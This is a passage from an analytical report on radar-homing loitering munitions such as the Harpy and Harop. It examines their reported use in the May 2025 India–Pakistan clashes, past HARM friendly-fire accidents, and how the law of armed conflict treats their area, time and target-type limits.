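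| Change after launch | Drone flying to coordinates | Weapon matching a signature |
|---|---|---|
| The crew switch the radar off | Continues its attack | Loses the signal and resumes its search |
| The radar moves 2 kilometres | Hits the old position | Can still attack if the radar transmits |
| A civil radar with a similar signal comes on 5 kilometres away | Is unaffected | May attack it |
| A bus parks where the radar stood | Hits the bus | Has no signal to home on |
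| Satellite navigation fails | May miss the target | Can still home, but may search the wrong area |

A person who programs coordinates has chosen a particular target before launch. The ICRC distinguishes autonomous weapons from others by whether a person makes that choice. But the weapon may still miss the chosen target. One Qasef-1 reportedly crash-landed near Aden's international airport in November 2016, and Conflict Armament Research does not explain why. The gyroscopes its investigators found measure tilt, not position, so the drone may have had little else to navigate by without satellite fixes.

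A weapon could also combine both methods by attacking only a matching radar close to a stored coordinate. A circle with a radius of 500 metres covers about 0.8 square kilometres, roughly a five-hundredth of the 20-kilometre box used earlier. If other transmitters were spread evenly, the expected number of false attacks would fall in the same proportion, provided the weapon could accurately determine its own position and the radar's. But it could not attack the targets for which armed forces buy loitering munitions, which are radars that have moved out of the circle or that nobody located before launch.

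## Combat use between India and Pakistan in May 2025

India owns the Harpy and the Harop and probably used both against Pakistani air defences in May 2025. The two governments published claims within hours, and wreckage fell in towns where reporters could reach it. Most of this evidence concerns weapons that never reached a radar, so it shows more about where such weapons come down than about how well their seekers choose targets.

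### Four days of strikes

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups. It did not attack Pakistan's air defences first, and it probably lost several aircraft. Ladwig (2026) argues in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* that India spared the radars that night to show restraint, though he has no direct evidence of an order to spare them.

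India accused Pakistan of sending drones and missiles against 15 places the following night, which Pakistan denied. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Pakistan’s Bid to Escalate Negated* (2025), Indian forces responded on the morning of 8 May by targeting air-defence radars and systems "at a number of locations in Pakistan". The Indian government added that it had "reliably learnt" that an air-defence system at Lahore was out of action.

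The phrase "reliably learnt" suggests second-hand information, which fits a Harpy slightly better than a camera-guided Harop. This is very weak evidence, because the Harop's camera is destroyed on impact and so does not show the damage either.

India attacked again on the night of 8–9 May. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), Indian officials said they had launched armed drones at four air-defence sites and destroyed one radar. There are fewer videos and photographs of this round than of the first. On 10 May India fired long-range missiles at Pakistani air bases, Pakistan fired missiles and drones at India, and a ceasefire followed the same day.

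### Which weapons, and how many

India's statement of 8 May does not name a weapon. Dawn's *25 Israeli-made drones used by India in attempt to attack Pakistan* (2025) noted that the Indian news agency ANI had reported that India used Harpys. Pakistan's military mentioned only Harops. On 14 May, Pradhan wrote in *Silent Wings Over Vermilion Skies* (2025) that official sources had still not confirmed which systems India had used. Indian media identified the Lahore target as a Chinese-made HQ-9B missile system, but the official statement quoted by The EurAsian Times does not.

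The best physical evidence is debris found in several parts of Pakistan, which the Stimson Center reports is consistent with Harpys and Harops. It also reports pieces of Banshees, British-made target drones that India probably sent as decoys. Weapons that explode on a target leave the fewest recognisable pieces. The debris makes it likely that India launched both Harpys and Harops, but it doesn't show which type hit a given radar or whether an operator approved the attack.

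Pakistan's count of downed Indian drones rose quickly. On 8 May its military spokesman first reported 12, and a press release later that day gave 25. The figure reached 29 in The Express Tribune's *Pakistan downs 29 Israeli-made Harop drones used by India* (2025). Another 48 from the following night and morning brought the total to 77, according to The Express Tribune's *Number of Indian drones downed by Pakistan reaches 77* (2025). Nine days later, an anonymous defence source said in The News' *How Pakistan thwarted India’s attempt to destroy its air defences* (2025) that India had sent more than 200 drones, including Harops and Harpys. The two totals don't conflict, because the larger one counts every drone sent and the smaller one only Harops shot down.

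The count of 77 may well include aircraft that were not Harops. Quwa (2025), a defence news site, described the Indian force on 8 May as a wide array of uncrewed aircraft. According to a Karachi police officer in Dawn's *Indian ‘kamikaze drones’ intercepted* (2025), a drone that fell on a house was two and a half feet (76 centimetres) long, whereas a Harop is about 2.5 metres long. The officer may have measured a fragment, but a Banshee or some other small drone could easily have been counted as a Harop.

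Some of the 77 drones may also have come down without being shot down. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis*, Usman Haider writes that it is impossible to tell from the public data which drones gunners shot down and which lost their way because of jamming, broke down or ran out of fuel. Any Harpy among them could also have destroyed itself, as Harpys do when they find no radar. From the ground, that would look much like a shootdown, with an explosion in the air followed by falling wreckage.

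### Damage to the radars

The most convincing evidence of a hit comes from Pakistan, which had good reason to deny it. Its spokesman said that one drone had partly succeeded in engaging a military target near Lahore, wounding four soldiers and causing "partial damage" to equipment. This is compatible with India's claim that it neutralised a system, because a radar with a shredded antenna is only partly damaged but can't find aircraft until someone replaces the antenna.

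Ladwig writes that debris analysis suggested at least one radar near Lahore was neutralised. He cites the Stimson Center's paper, but that paper infers the damage from Pakistan's admission and uses the debris only to identify the weapons. Ladwig's claim therefore adds no evidence about Lahore beyond what is in the Stimson paper.

The other well-known cases are early-warning radars at Chunian and Pasrur, in Pakistan's Punjab province. The main source is a January 2026 report by the military historian Adrien Fontanellaz for a Swiss research centre, the Centre d'Histoire et de Prospective Militaires, which Swarajya's *Pakistan-China Spin On Operation Sindoor Crumbles* (2026) quotes at length. Fontanellaz writes that India struck eight air-defence sites on 8 May and four more the next day, and that images show at least these two radars were neutralised. Swarajya is an Indian magazine that plainly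 favours the Indian account, but Fontanellaz did not simply adopt that account, since he also concluded that Pakistan had won the opening night, according to The Wire's *Pakistan had tactical victory on first night of Op Sindoor*.

Haider disagrees about the images, writing that no commercially available imagery supports India's claims to have destroyed radars at Chunian, Pasrur and Arifwala. Both men could be right if the pictures came from the Indian government. bne IntelliNews' *India releases satellite imagery confirming strikes hit key Pakistani military installations* (2025) reports that at a briefing on 11 May, India showed satellite images of damage and claimed hits on eight air bases and two radar sites. India chose to release these images, as Azerbaijan did with its strike footage.

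A genuine picture of a wrecked radar at Chunian might show damage that a Harpy or Harop didn't cause. ThePrint reports that Colonel Qureshi, an Indian military spokeswoman, listed Chunian among the bases that India hit with air-launched precision munitions and missiles, and said Indian forces had also targeted the radar at Pasrur. The other bases on her list match the missile strikes of 10 May. An image taken after that date would show the combined damage from every strike on the site. Lahore is therefore the only case in which both sides agree that a drone did the damage.

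The number of sites "struck" may include some that were attacked but not hit. Indian officials said on 9 May that they had launched drones at four sites and destroyed one radar. Fontanellaz appears to count all four sites as struck, and Layton (2025) also says India struck four, while losing 48 drones. If "struck" means only "attacked" here, it may mean the same for the eight sites on 8 May, and the total of twelve would then count the sites India attacked rather than those it successfully hit.

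### Harm away from the radars

Dawn's reporters collected the following incidents from 8 May.

| Place | Harm | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Near Lahore | Four soldiers wounded, equipment partly damaged | A drone that got through the defences |
| Miano, Sindh | One civilian killed, one injured | Indian drone activity, with no details |
| Near the Rawalpindi cricket stadium | One person killed, two injured | A drone crash |
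| Near Jabbi Kasran, Attock district | A farmer killed | The fall of a downed drone |
| Peer Jhand, Gujrat district | Hole through a roof into a ground-floor room | Falling drone parts |
| Westridge, Rawalpindi | House damaged | A drone crash on the roof |
| Sharafi Goth, Karachi | Roof partly damaged | A drone falling on the house |

The soldiers wounded near Lahore were almost certainly at or beside the intended target. Pakistan described the target as military, and India said it was attacking air defences. A Harpy's warhead explodes just above the radar antenna, so it endangers anyone working nearby even when the limits on area, time and target type work.

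The farmer's death in Attock district is the clearest case of harm from an interception. Reportedly, Pakistani forces brought down a drone and the man was fatally injured where it fell. Nobody has identified a radar near him.

The cause of the crash at the Rawalpindi stadium is less certain. The army listed Rawalpindi among the places where it had neutralised drones, which suggests gunfire or jamming. But Dawn reports only a crash, which engine failure would explain equally well. A police officer said that more people might have died if the stadium's food street had been fully open. The weapon is unlikely to have selected the stadium as its target. Rawalpindi is a garrison city, and a drone on its way to a military site there could come down on a busy road.

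Miano is the least documented of these incidents. The army's spokesman attributed the death to Indian drones and included Miano in his list of interceptions. No account describes how the drone came down, what it hit or whether its warhead exploded. His list makes interception the most likely cause, but the drone could instead have attacked the wrong object.

A false match would be difficult to recognise from such reports. Investigators would want to know whether the weapon dived steeply, whether its warhead detonated at the designed height and whether anything nearby was transmitting. A shallow crash with the warhead intact would suggest damage or malfunction, while a steep dive at an airport radar would suggest a false match by the seeker. None of these accounts mentions a hit on a civil radar. *Indian border cities sound blackout sirens* (Kapoor, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) reports that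 the airports at Karachi, Lahore and Islamabad were closed for much of the day, but their radars may still have been transmitting.

Dawn concluded that most of the drones had apparently missed their targets and caused damage in densely populated areas. The damage is well documented, but "missed" suggests an aiming error. A drone that loses a wing on the way crashes without having selected a target, so the crash is not evidence about its emitter library.

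### Where a damaged weapon falls

A loitering munition needs a working engine, control surfaces and navigation system to stay within an area limit. If gunfire destroys one of these, the munition may be unable to stay within the limit, and its height, its speed and the wind largely determine where it lands.

An intact weapon with a dead engine can land much farther from its area than a badly broken one. If a Harpy's engine stops at 3,000 metres and the aircraft glides 8 metres forward for every metre it drops, it would come down 24 kilometres away in still air, farther than the full width of the 20-kilometre search box used earlier. If gunfire instead tears off a wing at that height, the wreck might fall at 50 metres a second and reach the ground in a minute. A 36-kilometre-an-hour wind would push it at most about 600 metres in that time.

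To keep every such glide over ground they had checked, planners would have to examine an area 68 kilometres wide, more than 11 times the size of the box. They would also have to look for people, and not only for transmitters that the weapon could mistake for its target, because falling wreckage can kill a farmer miles from any electronics. The weapon must also cross the land between the launcher and the search area, where gunners may hit it before it starts searching.

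The limit on target type does not protect people on the ground from wreckage. A shorter time limit helps somewhat, because it leaves fewer hours in which the engine can fail or gunners can fire on the munition, but it does not protect people under the munition's inbound route.

Jamming does not reliably make these drones harmless either. The anonymous source in The News said that most of the drones lost contact with their base under jamming and then landed by themselves, "doing no harm". This is hard to believe of a weapon with a warhead and no known landing gear. The account also applies only to drones that need a data link. A Harpy flies its mission without one and would keep searching, perhaps outside its area if the jamming also blocked satellite navigation.

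The defender's tactics also affect where the wreckage lands. Arab News' *Pakistan says India sending drones to detect location of weapons system* (2025) reports that Defence Minister Khawaja Asif told parliament the drones had flown so far into Pakistan because its forces, to avoid revealing their positions, held their fire until the drones came down to a "safe limit". The source in The News described guns shooting drones at the points they were heading for. Holding fire protects the guns and their radars, but when the defended site is in a city, the wreckage falls on the city.

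### Keeping radars silent

According to the same source, Pakistan switched off its air-defence radars, including those of its anti-aircraft guns, while Indian drones were overhead. Asif's account is consistent with this, but both men had reason to present it as planned, because they were explaining why Indian drones had got through. Fontanellaz provides some outside support, writing that several undamaged radars stopped transmitting to avoid attracting strikes, which greatly reduced how much of its own airspace Pakistan could see, and how well.

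A Harpy breaks off its attack when a radar stops transmitting, and it never targets a radar that is already off when it arrives. Switching off protects a radar less well against a Harop, because the operator can use a camera to look for a large radar at a site already known from satellite images. The early-warning radars at Chunian and Pasrur were at fixed sites, so switching them off could not have hidden their positions from a missile aimed at coordinates.

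Haider judges the Indian campaign by radars destroyed per drone launched, a ratio he calls almost negligible. That is fair on his figures, since two radars for 77 weapons would be under 3 per cent, even if loitering munitions destroyed both. But suppression also succeeds when crews keep their radars off, as Pakistan's reportedly did. In *When Strategy Met Geopolitics* (Naik and Fontanellaz, 2026), Fontanellaz credits India's loitering munitions with degrading Pakistan's air defences before the missile strikes of 10 May. How much this helped is uncertain, because India fired those missiles from its own airspace and they might have got through anyway.

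A limit on target type lets the attacker choose before launch which radar signals the weapon may attack, but the defenders control whether, when and where those signals appear. For example, a crew might launch a Harpy at six in the morning, expecting it to find a missile radar within two hours. If the radar's operators keep it off until noon, then drive into a town and switch it on when they hear aircraft, the Harpy would attack in the town while still within all its limits. The operators would have determined the time and place of the attack, possibly without knowing that a weapon was overhead.

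Keeping radars off can also increase the danger to everyone else. If the enemy radar that the weapon would have attacked after two hours never comes on, the weapon may search for the full nine hours. Under the earlier assumptions, that makes a false attack about two and a half times as likely. A larger share of the signals the seeker detects also comes from civil radars and other transmitters that it should ignore.

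### Using drones to make radars transmit

When defenders keep their radars off, an attacker can send decoys to get them switched on, as Azerbaijan reportedly did with its remotely flown biplanes. India may have used the Banshees this way, but no public account describes a particular Pakistani radar that was switched on in response to one and then attacked.

More sources describe Pakistan doing this to India. Theatrum Belli's *Guerre indo-pakistanaise*, a French summary of Fontanellaz's report, puts the Pakistani total at more than a thousand drones, a mix of cheap decoys and armed aircraft. They were meant to overload India's defences and force them to switch on so that Pakistan could locate them. Pakistan denied sending any drones before the night of 9–10 May.

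India, too, kept most of its radars off. According to the passages Swarajya quotes, Indian forces combined data from optical sensors, a few active radars and civilian reports, and switched on missile batteries only when a target was well within range. Anti-aircraft guns destroyed more than half of the Pakistani drones. Fontanellaz concludes that Pakistan failed to map India's radars accurately after its first wave.

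The News describes a more successful attack. Its source says that Turkish-designed Yiha-III drones drew fire from an Indian S-400 battery at Adampur on the last night and reported the battery's position, and that a Pakistani JF-17 fighter then destroyed one of the battery's radars with a missile. Ladwig treats the claim as contested, and the Stimson Center found virtually no observable damage to Indian military sites after 7 May.

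Whatever happened at Adampur, the method differs from the Harpy's because one aircraft finds the radar and another attacks it. This leaves time for a person to check on a map what else is at the radar's position. According to the source, Indian drones also sent the positions of Pakistani batteries back to their bases, which sounds more like a drone with a data link than a fire-and-forget Harpy.

Using decoys to provoke radars into transmitting could even make a limit on target type more selective. An air-traffic radar transmits whether or not a decoy appears, while a radar that switches on just as the decoy comes within range probably belongs to an air-defence unit. The timing therefore gives evidence of the radar's purpose that frequency and pulse width do not. A weapon could use this evidence by ignoring every signal that was present before the decoy arrived, but no public account suggests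 that India programmed its Harpys this way.

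## Accidents with other radar-homing missiles

There is no well-documented public case of a Harpy attacking the wrong radar. Faster radar-homing missiles have hit friendly forces several times, and armed forces have acknowledged some of these accidents. Most involve the American HARM, which pilots have fired thousands of times in combat. Like the Harpy, the HARM follows a radar signal without identifying who is sending it.

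### American radars hit in 1991

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* (1991) gives the Pentagon's final tally of accidental attacks in that year's Gulf War. At least four HARMs fired at Iraqi radars switched to other frequencies in flight and picked up American radars. Two hit ground sites, killing one Marine and wounding three. The other two exploded near American warships and hurt nobody.

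A list in Stars and Stripes (1991), printed that August, dates the Marine's death to 23 February, when a HARM from an "undetermined source" struck a radar unit of the 1st Marine Division. This weakens the magazine's explanation, because if investigators did not know which aircraft had fired the missile, they could hardly know which Iraqi radar its crew had aimed at. They may have found out by December, when the magazine published its account, but the magazine qualifies its explanation with "evidently". The damage would have been the same if the crew had aimed at the Marines' radar by mistake.

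The two warships were probably the frigates Nicholas and Jarrett. Naval Intelligence Professionals' *H059.1 Desert Storm Part 2 (February 1991)* (2021) describes an explosion on 3 February that lightly damaged the Nicholas with shrapnel, and gives a stray HARM as a more likely cause than a mine. Stars and Stripes lists a suspected HARM near the Jarrett on 24 February.

If the seekers did switch radars in flight, the target-class limit failed. These accounts mention no area limit that might have stopped the missiles from attacking friendly positions. An exclusion zone like the one the US Air Force later tested on an upgraded HARM could have protected the Marines' radar if planners knew where the radar was. Drawing a zone around a moving ship would have been harder.

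In April 1972, during the Vietnam War, two American Shrikes, an older type of radar-homing missile, also hit the US Navy ship Worden, reportedly killing one sailor. The missiles were probably following one of the ship's radars. Without the Navy's findings, it is impossible to tell whether the aircrew mistook the ship for a radar on the coast or fired at a coastal radar that the missiles then lost. The first would be a failure of human judgement before launch, and the second a failure of the target-class limit.

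### The B-52 bomber

Another HARM apparently hit an American B-52 bomber during the 1991 war. The fullest account is an article by The War Zone, a defence news site. B-52s were flying very low into Iraq at night while F-4G aircraft above them watched for enemy radars. An F-4G crew detected what they took to be the radar of an anti-aircraft gun battery in the bombers' path and fired a HARM at it. The missile exploded just behind one of the bombers and tore off almost everything behind its tail fin. The bomber's crew landed at Jeddah in Saudi Arabia.

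The War Zone describes the F-4G crew's reasoning as the least clear part of the story. In its view, a real gun radar was probably there and the crew fired "in the blind", before anyone had identified the type of radar. Others claim that the crew mistook the B-52's own radar for an Iraqi one. Accounts also differ on whether the missile homed in on the radar that aimed the B-52's tail guns or another in the tail that warned of approaching missiles. The article cites no official inquiry that settled either question.

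In the likelier version, the fault was in how the threat library sorted signals. Many gun radars have similar signatures, so the library put them in one general category for anti-aircraft artillery, which also took in the signals from the B-52's tail. This resembles the earlier made-up example, in which a library entry's wider frequency range let in an airport radar. The United States knew what its own bombers' radars transmitted, but that did not help once the library had put those transmissions in the same category as signals from Iraqi guns.

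An area limit could not have prevented this accident, because the F-4Gs were protecting the B-52s and any area that covered the threat also had to cover the bombers. That left the target-class limit and the crew's judgement, and a crew that fires at a general category relies almost entirely on the library. Of the accidents described here, this one most resembles launch-time authorisation, since the crew approved an attack on a type of signal without establishing which radar was sending it.

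### The house in Sofia

On the evening of 28 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a HARM wrecked a house in a suburb of Sofia, the capital of neighbouring Bulgaria. Nobody was hurt. According to CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*, NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, said that a Yugoslav ground radar had locked on to a NATO jet and the pilot had fired in self-defence. The radar then shut down, and the missile strayed across the border.

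By this account, the pilot correctly judged that the radar was hostile, and the missile at first followed the right signal. But no area limit confined the missile to Yugoslavia once the signal had gone. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* said that a HARM that lost its signal would fly on to the end of its range and fall. They also speculated that the Yugoslav crew might have deliberately provoked a shot near the border and then switched off their radar.

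The distances fit NATO's account only if the HARM could fly farther than the 30 miles (48 kilometres) given in the newspaper's article, because CBS News puts the suburb 40 miles (64 kilometres) from the border. Scharre and Horowitz give the missile a maximum range of 90 kilometres, which would have let a jet up to about 26 kilometres inside Yugoslavia hit the suburb. Bulgarian officials said at first that a NATO aircraft had entered their airspace, and a missile fired from there would have had less distance to cover.

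NATO's explanation is more likely, because the missile hit an empty house and neither news report mentions a radar nearby. The missile could also have picked up a second radar, as HARMs reportedly did in 1991. Sofia has an airport, and a seeker that had lost its target might have found another signal there.

NATO commanders were reviewing the incident the next day, and Shea said they would consider how to make such accidents less likely. Neither report gives a finding. The missile that hit the house in Sofia was one of several that fell on Bulgaria during the conflict. In a written answer dated 7 June, in Hansard (1999), a British minister put the total so far at six and said none had injured anyone. NATO admitted that five had come from its aircraft in error, and the sixth was believed to be Yugoslav.

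### The Patriot radar near Najaf

In the fourth case, the missile hit the radar the pilot had fired at. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American F-16 was flying about 30 miles south of Najaf when the radar of an American Patriot air-defence battery locked on to it. The pilot fired a HARM, which damaged the radar. The crew escaped injury because the radar stood some distance from the main battery, according to a US official cited in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003).

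The pilot had reason to fear a lock-on from any radar. A day earlier, a Patriot had shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. A Trench Art article that draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the war reports that many allied pilots thought Patriots were more dangerous than any Iraqi missile. The Air Force insisted that the F-16 pilot did not know the radar was a Patriot's. Another F-16 pilot was openly glad that there was one fewer Patriot radar to target them, but this shows only how some pilots felt afterwards.

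Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, also thought the pilot might have taken the radar for an Iraqi one. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the pilot "did the right thing". That is a fair view of a decision made in seconds by someone who may have been about to die. But if the Air Force's account is correct, the failure was still one of human judgement, because the pilot misjudged whose radar it was before launch and the seeker then homed on the radar the pilot meant to hit.

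Coyle expected investigators to look at the Patriot's automated mode, in which the radar could lock on to an aircraft without an operator's intervention. If that happened here, the pilot was reacting to an automated error, and nobody on the ground had decided to threaten the jet.

US Central Command, which ran the war, opened an investigation to find "procedural changes" that would protect both aircrews and Patriot crews, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. None of these accounts includes the investigation's findings on this shot. According to Trench Art, after a Patriot killed a US Navy pilot on 2 April, commanders barred Patriot crews from using fully automatic firing and told pilots to use a more reliable identification signal. These measures made Patriots less likely to attack aircraft but did not change what a HARM would home on.

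A target-class limit might have prevented this accident. The United States knew the Patriot radar's signature, and a missile limited to Iraqi radar types could have rejected it as a target, as long as none of those types had a similar signal. A Harpy crew hunting Soviet-designed radars would have no reason to put the Patriot radar in the emitter library.

### How a HARM differs from a Harpy

The two weapons find their targets in broadly the same way but fly very differently. Scharre and Horowitz calculate both flight times from published speeds and ranges. The table adds the chance that a silent transmitter comes on while the weapon is in the air, assuming, as before, that each transmitter comes on once every five hours on average.

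| | HARM | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | Over 1,200 km/h | 185 km/h |
| Maximum range | 90 km | 500 km (Scharre and Horowitz) or 200 km (IAI) |
| Time in flight | About 4.5 minutes | At least 2.7 hours (Scharre and Horowitz), up to 9 hours (IAI) |
| Chance that a silent transmitter comes on | 1.5% | 42% in 2.7 hours, 83% in 9 hours |
| Warhead | About 66 kg | About 15 kg |
| If the radar goes silent | Flies on and falls | Breaks off and resumes its search |

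The HARM's flight may be even shorter. The War Zone describes the missile as accelerating towards twice the speed of sound, at which it would cover 90 kilometres in just over two minutes.

The difference in area is less obvious. Suppose each seeker can detect a radar up to 10 kilometres to either side of its path. A HARM fired to its full range passes over a strip of 1,800 square kilometres, more than four times the area of the 20-kilometre box used earlier, but it passes over each part only once. A Harpy that averages 120 kilometres an hour for nine hours flies far enough to cover that box 54 times. It searches the box for about 120 times as long as the HARM searches its strip.

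A HARM runs out of fuel before it can search, which is the main reason Scharre and Horowitz classify the two weapons differently.

The HARM's short flight gives little protection to a radar that is already transmitting. The Patriot's radar was on before the pilot fired, and the B-52's tail radars probably were too, since the gunners were watching for Iraqi fighters. A strict time limit would not have prevented either accident. These accidents are therefore useful evidence about target-class limits, but they provide almost no evidence about weapons that search for hours.

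### What carries over to the Harpy

The seeker on a radar-hunting loitering munition cannot tell friend from foe either. A Harpy crew that loaded a catch-all entry for gun radars into the target library would run the same risk as the F-4G crew, and the safety of friendly units inside the search area would depend on the library's accuracy.

The 1991 accidents are more worrying for a loitering weapon in one respect. A Harpy that loses one radar is designed to home on another, whereas a HARM that does so has done something its crew did not intend. If the second radar belongs to a friendly unit, the Harpy repeats the apparent error of 1991 without any malfunction.

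A Harpy crew does not face the F-16 pilot's split-second decision, because nobody fires a Harpy to escape an incoming missile. The crew can take an hour before launch to ask where friendly radars are and check the library against them. But that information could be hours old when the Harpy attacks, while the pilot was reacting to something happening at that moment.

A Harpy flies too slowly to catch some victims, such as a B-52, but it could catch a ship. Its low speed also leaves time to measure a signal again before attacking. A two-minute delay to do so uses up at least 40 kilometres of a HARM's flight, nearly half its range, but only 4 kilometres of a Harpy's. A commander who learns that a friendly unit has driven into the search area may also have time to order its radar off, which would rarely be possible with a missile that arrives in under five minutes. However, there is no public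 evidence of how long a Harpy checks a signal before it dives, or of armies having a procedure for such warnings.

The ability to break off an attack would probably have prevented the damage in Sofia. A Harpy that lost the target radar's signal near the border would have returned to its search pattern, and with working navigation it would have stayed on the Yugoslav side. Breaking off would not have helped the B-52 or the Patriot battery, whose crews had no reason to think an American weapon was homing on their signals. A Harpy with a navigation fault also has enough fuel to stray much farther than a HARM can.

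### Why these accidents do not give an error rate

Investigators can sometimes calculate a failure rate from combat. John Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, reports in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) that two of the system's 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in 2003, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent, but the Army at least knew how many times the system had fired and what it had hit.

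The firing totals for the HARM are much larger but much less informative. *Air-Delivered Munitions in Desert Storm*, a web page that transcribes figures from the official American survey of the war, lists 1,961 HARMs and 78 Shrikes for 1991, but says the numbers may include missiles that crews jettisoned or lost when their aircraft went down. The survey, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gulf War Air Power Survey, Volume 5*, says some of the logistics data behind its tables has gaps.

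The Pentagon's four cases and the B-52 make five known accidents, or about one for every 390 HARMs. This rate is not the chance that a HARM attacks the wrong radar, because the Pentagon's tally includes only harm to the coalition's own side and would omit a HARM that hit an Iraqi airport's radar or a house in Basra. The tally, as the magazine reported it, also leaves out the B-52, so other cases may be missing too.

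As in the trials, the error rate should also be calculated using only the missiles that passed near a radar they should have ignored, not all those fired. Five accidents would mean an error rate of 0.5 per cent if 1,000 missiles passed near such a radar, but 5 per cent if only 100 did. Nobody has published how many did, and the number would be difficult to reconstruct now.

*Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (Lambeth, 2002) reports that at least 743 HARMs were fired in 1999. The five missiles that NATO admitted dropping on Bulgaria are equal to 0.7 per cent of that total, but the parliamentary answer does not say that all five were HARMs. Even if they were, the percentage would show only how often a missile crossed one particular border.

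Lambeth also quotes an American commander who said that Serbian crews would transmit for 20 seconds and then shut down. A HARM flying at 1,200 kilometres an hour covers less than 7 kilometres in that time, so many of the missiles must have lost their signal well before they arrived. The events before the Sofia accident were therefore probably routine, but the missile came down in an unusual place. Bulgaria had good reason to report a missile that landed in its capital, while one that fell in a Serbian field might never have been included in any public count.

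Well over half of the HARMs fired in 1999 were pre-emptive shots, many of them around Belgrade. Crews planned these shots in advance instead of waiting for a radar to transmit. That makes them more like a Harpy launch than the Sofia shot, which NATO said was a reaction to a lock-on. The best available substitute for a combat record of the Harpy would be a record of what each pre-emptive missile hit and which other radars were transmitting nearby, but Lambeth doesn't give one.

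## How legal and policy reviews treat the three limits

No treaty deals specifically with loitering munitions, so the general law of armed conflict applies. Its duties fall on the people who plan and order attacks. A Harpy's planners must meet most of these duties at launch, hours before anyone can know which radar the weapon will hit. Most official texts on such weapons rely on limits on area, time and target type to make this possible, but rarely state how tight the limits must be.

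### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The fullest statement of the rules is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Among the Harpy's reported users, China, South Korea and Chile have joined the treaty, while Israel, India and Turkey have not. The United States has not joined either. States outside the treaty generally accept its basic rules as customary law, which binds everyone, though they dispute some details.

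Distinction means attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. An enemy air-defence radar normally meets both conditions, but an identical radar in a neutral country does not, even though it sends the same signal.

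The Protocol also bans attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. On a strict reading of "specific", a person must have picked out a particular radar, which rules out launching a Harpy without a known target. On a looser reading, an attack meets the requirement if only military objectives in the area can trigger the weapon. The looser reading fits existing practice better, because states regulate anti-tank mines without banning them all, even though the soldiers who lay them don't know which tank will set them off.

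But under the looser reading, the launch is lawful only if the three limits can be expected to exclude everything else, so the false-match rate matters legally as well as technically. No treaty sets a maximum rate. Lawyers judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A rare error by a well-tested seeker would therefore not by itself make a launch unlawful, though a commander who had never asked how often the seeker makes mistakes would be harder to defend.

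Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A planner can estimate both for a known target, but with a Harpy the planner has to consider every place in the area where a matching radar might transmit, at any time during the flight. A school that is empty at six in the morning may be full at ten. The radar's military value can also change, because one that threatens an air raid at seven may matter much less after the aircraft have left.

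The principle of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel an attack if they learn that it would be unlawful. For a Harpy, verification means surveying the area for other transmitters and checking the emitter library against them. If the same force also owns Harops, whose operators can see the target, it needs a good reason to send a Harpy, which has no camera. Heavy jamming of data links would be such a reason. The duty to cancel has little effect if the crew cannot recall the weapon. Crews cannot recall a ballistic missile either, but it arrives in minutes, so the situation has less time to change.

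When the "attack" begins also matters. If each dive is a separate attack, nobody applies these tests to it knowing what the target is. If the attack begins at launch, a person applies them, but to a period of up to nine hours and an area of up to hundreds of square kilometres at once.

### A lawful radar beside a hospital

Critics often illustrate the proportionality problem with an enemy radar parked beside a hospital. The radar is a lawful target, and its signal matches the munition's library. But the seeker cannot detect the hospital or weigh the patients' lives against the military value of the radar, so the commander must make that judgement at launch, for the whole area and period of the search.

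Averaging expected harm over the whole area can hide the danger to one place within it. Suppose planners see a 2 per cent chance that the radar the weapon finds will be beside the hospital, where the explosion would kill or injure 30 people, and expect no civilian harm anywhere else. The expected harm from the launch is 0.02 × 30, or 0.6 casualties, which a commander might well accept in return for an important missile radar. A commander who knew that the radar was beside the hospital would expect 30 casualties and might have to call off the attack. Both estimates are correct given what each commander knows, but the first commander also knows where the hospital is, and the duty of precaution requires them to use that knowledge if they can.

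The usual reply is to leave the hospital out of the permitted area, which can still leave the attacker nearly all of that area. Banning attacks within 500 metres of a hospital removes about 0.8 square kilometres, so ten hospitals would remove only 2 per cent of the 20-kilometre box used earlier.

However, the rule works only if the weapon checks a radar's position before it dives, which the Harpy might not do. Without that check, the weapon could route around the hospital and still attack a radar next to it. Planners would then need an area with no hospital within the seeker's range, which would rule out most populated places.

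Poor navigation can also make the rule unworkable. After nine hours of jamming in the earlier example, the weapon was about 17 kilometres from its calculated position. A safety margin that wide around one hospital would cover more than 900 square kilometres, over twice the size of the box. After two hours, the margin would need to be under 4 kilometres and cover about a tenth of the box, so a short time limit can keep an area limit usable.

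Planners also cannot exclude sites they don't know about, such as a field hospital that opened overnight. In a dense city, excluding every protected site might leave no area to attack. A radar crew can also drive into a populated district after the launch. The Protocol requires defenders, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas, and it forbids them to use hospitals as shields. But the attacker must still meet the duty of proportionality when a defender breaks these rules. In these places, using a loitering munition may be lawful only if an operator approves the attack, and sometimes even an approved attack would cause too much harm.

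### Civil and dual-use radars

An airport radar that serves only civil flights is a civilian object, and so is the navigation radar on a merchant ship. Hospital ships also carry navigation radars and have special legal protection. An accidental hit on any of these is not automatically a war crime. But planners who load a library entry broad enough to include them, without checking what is in the area, have probably failed in their duty of precaution.

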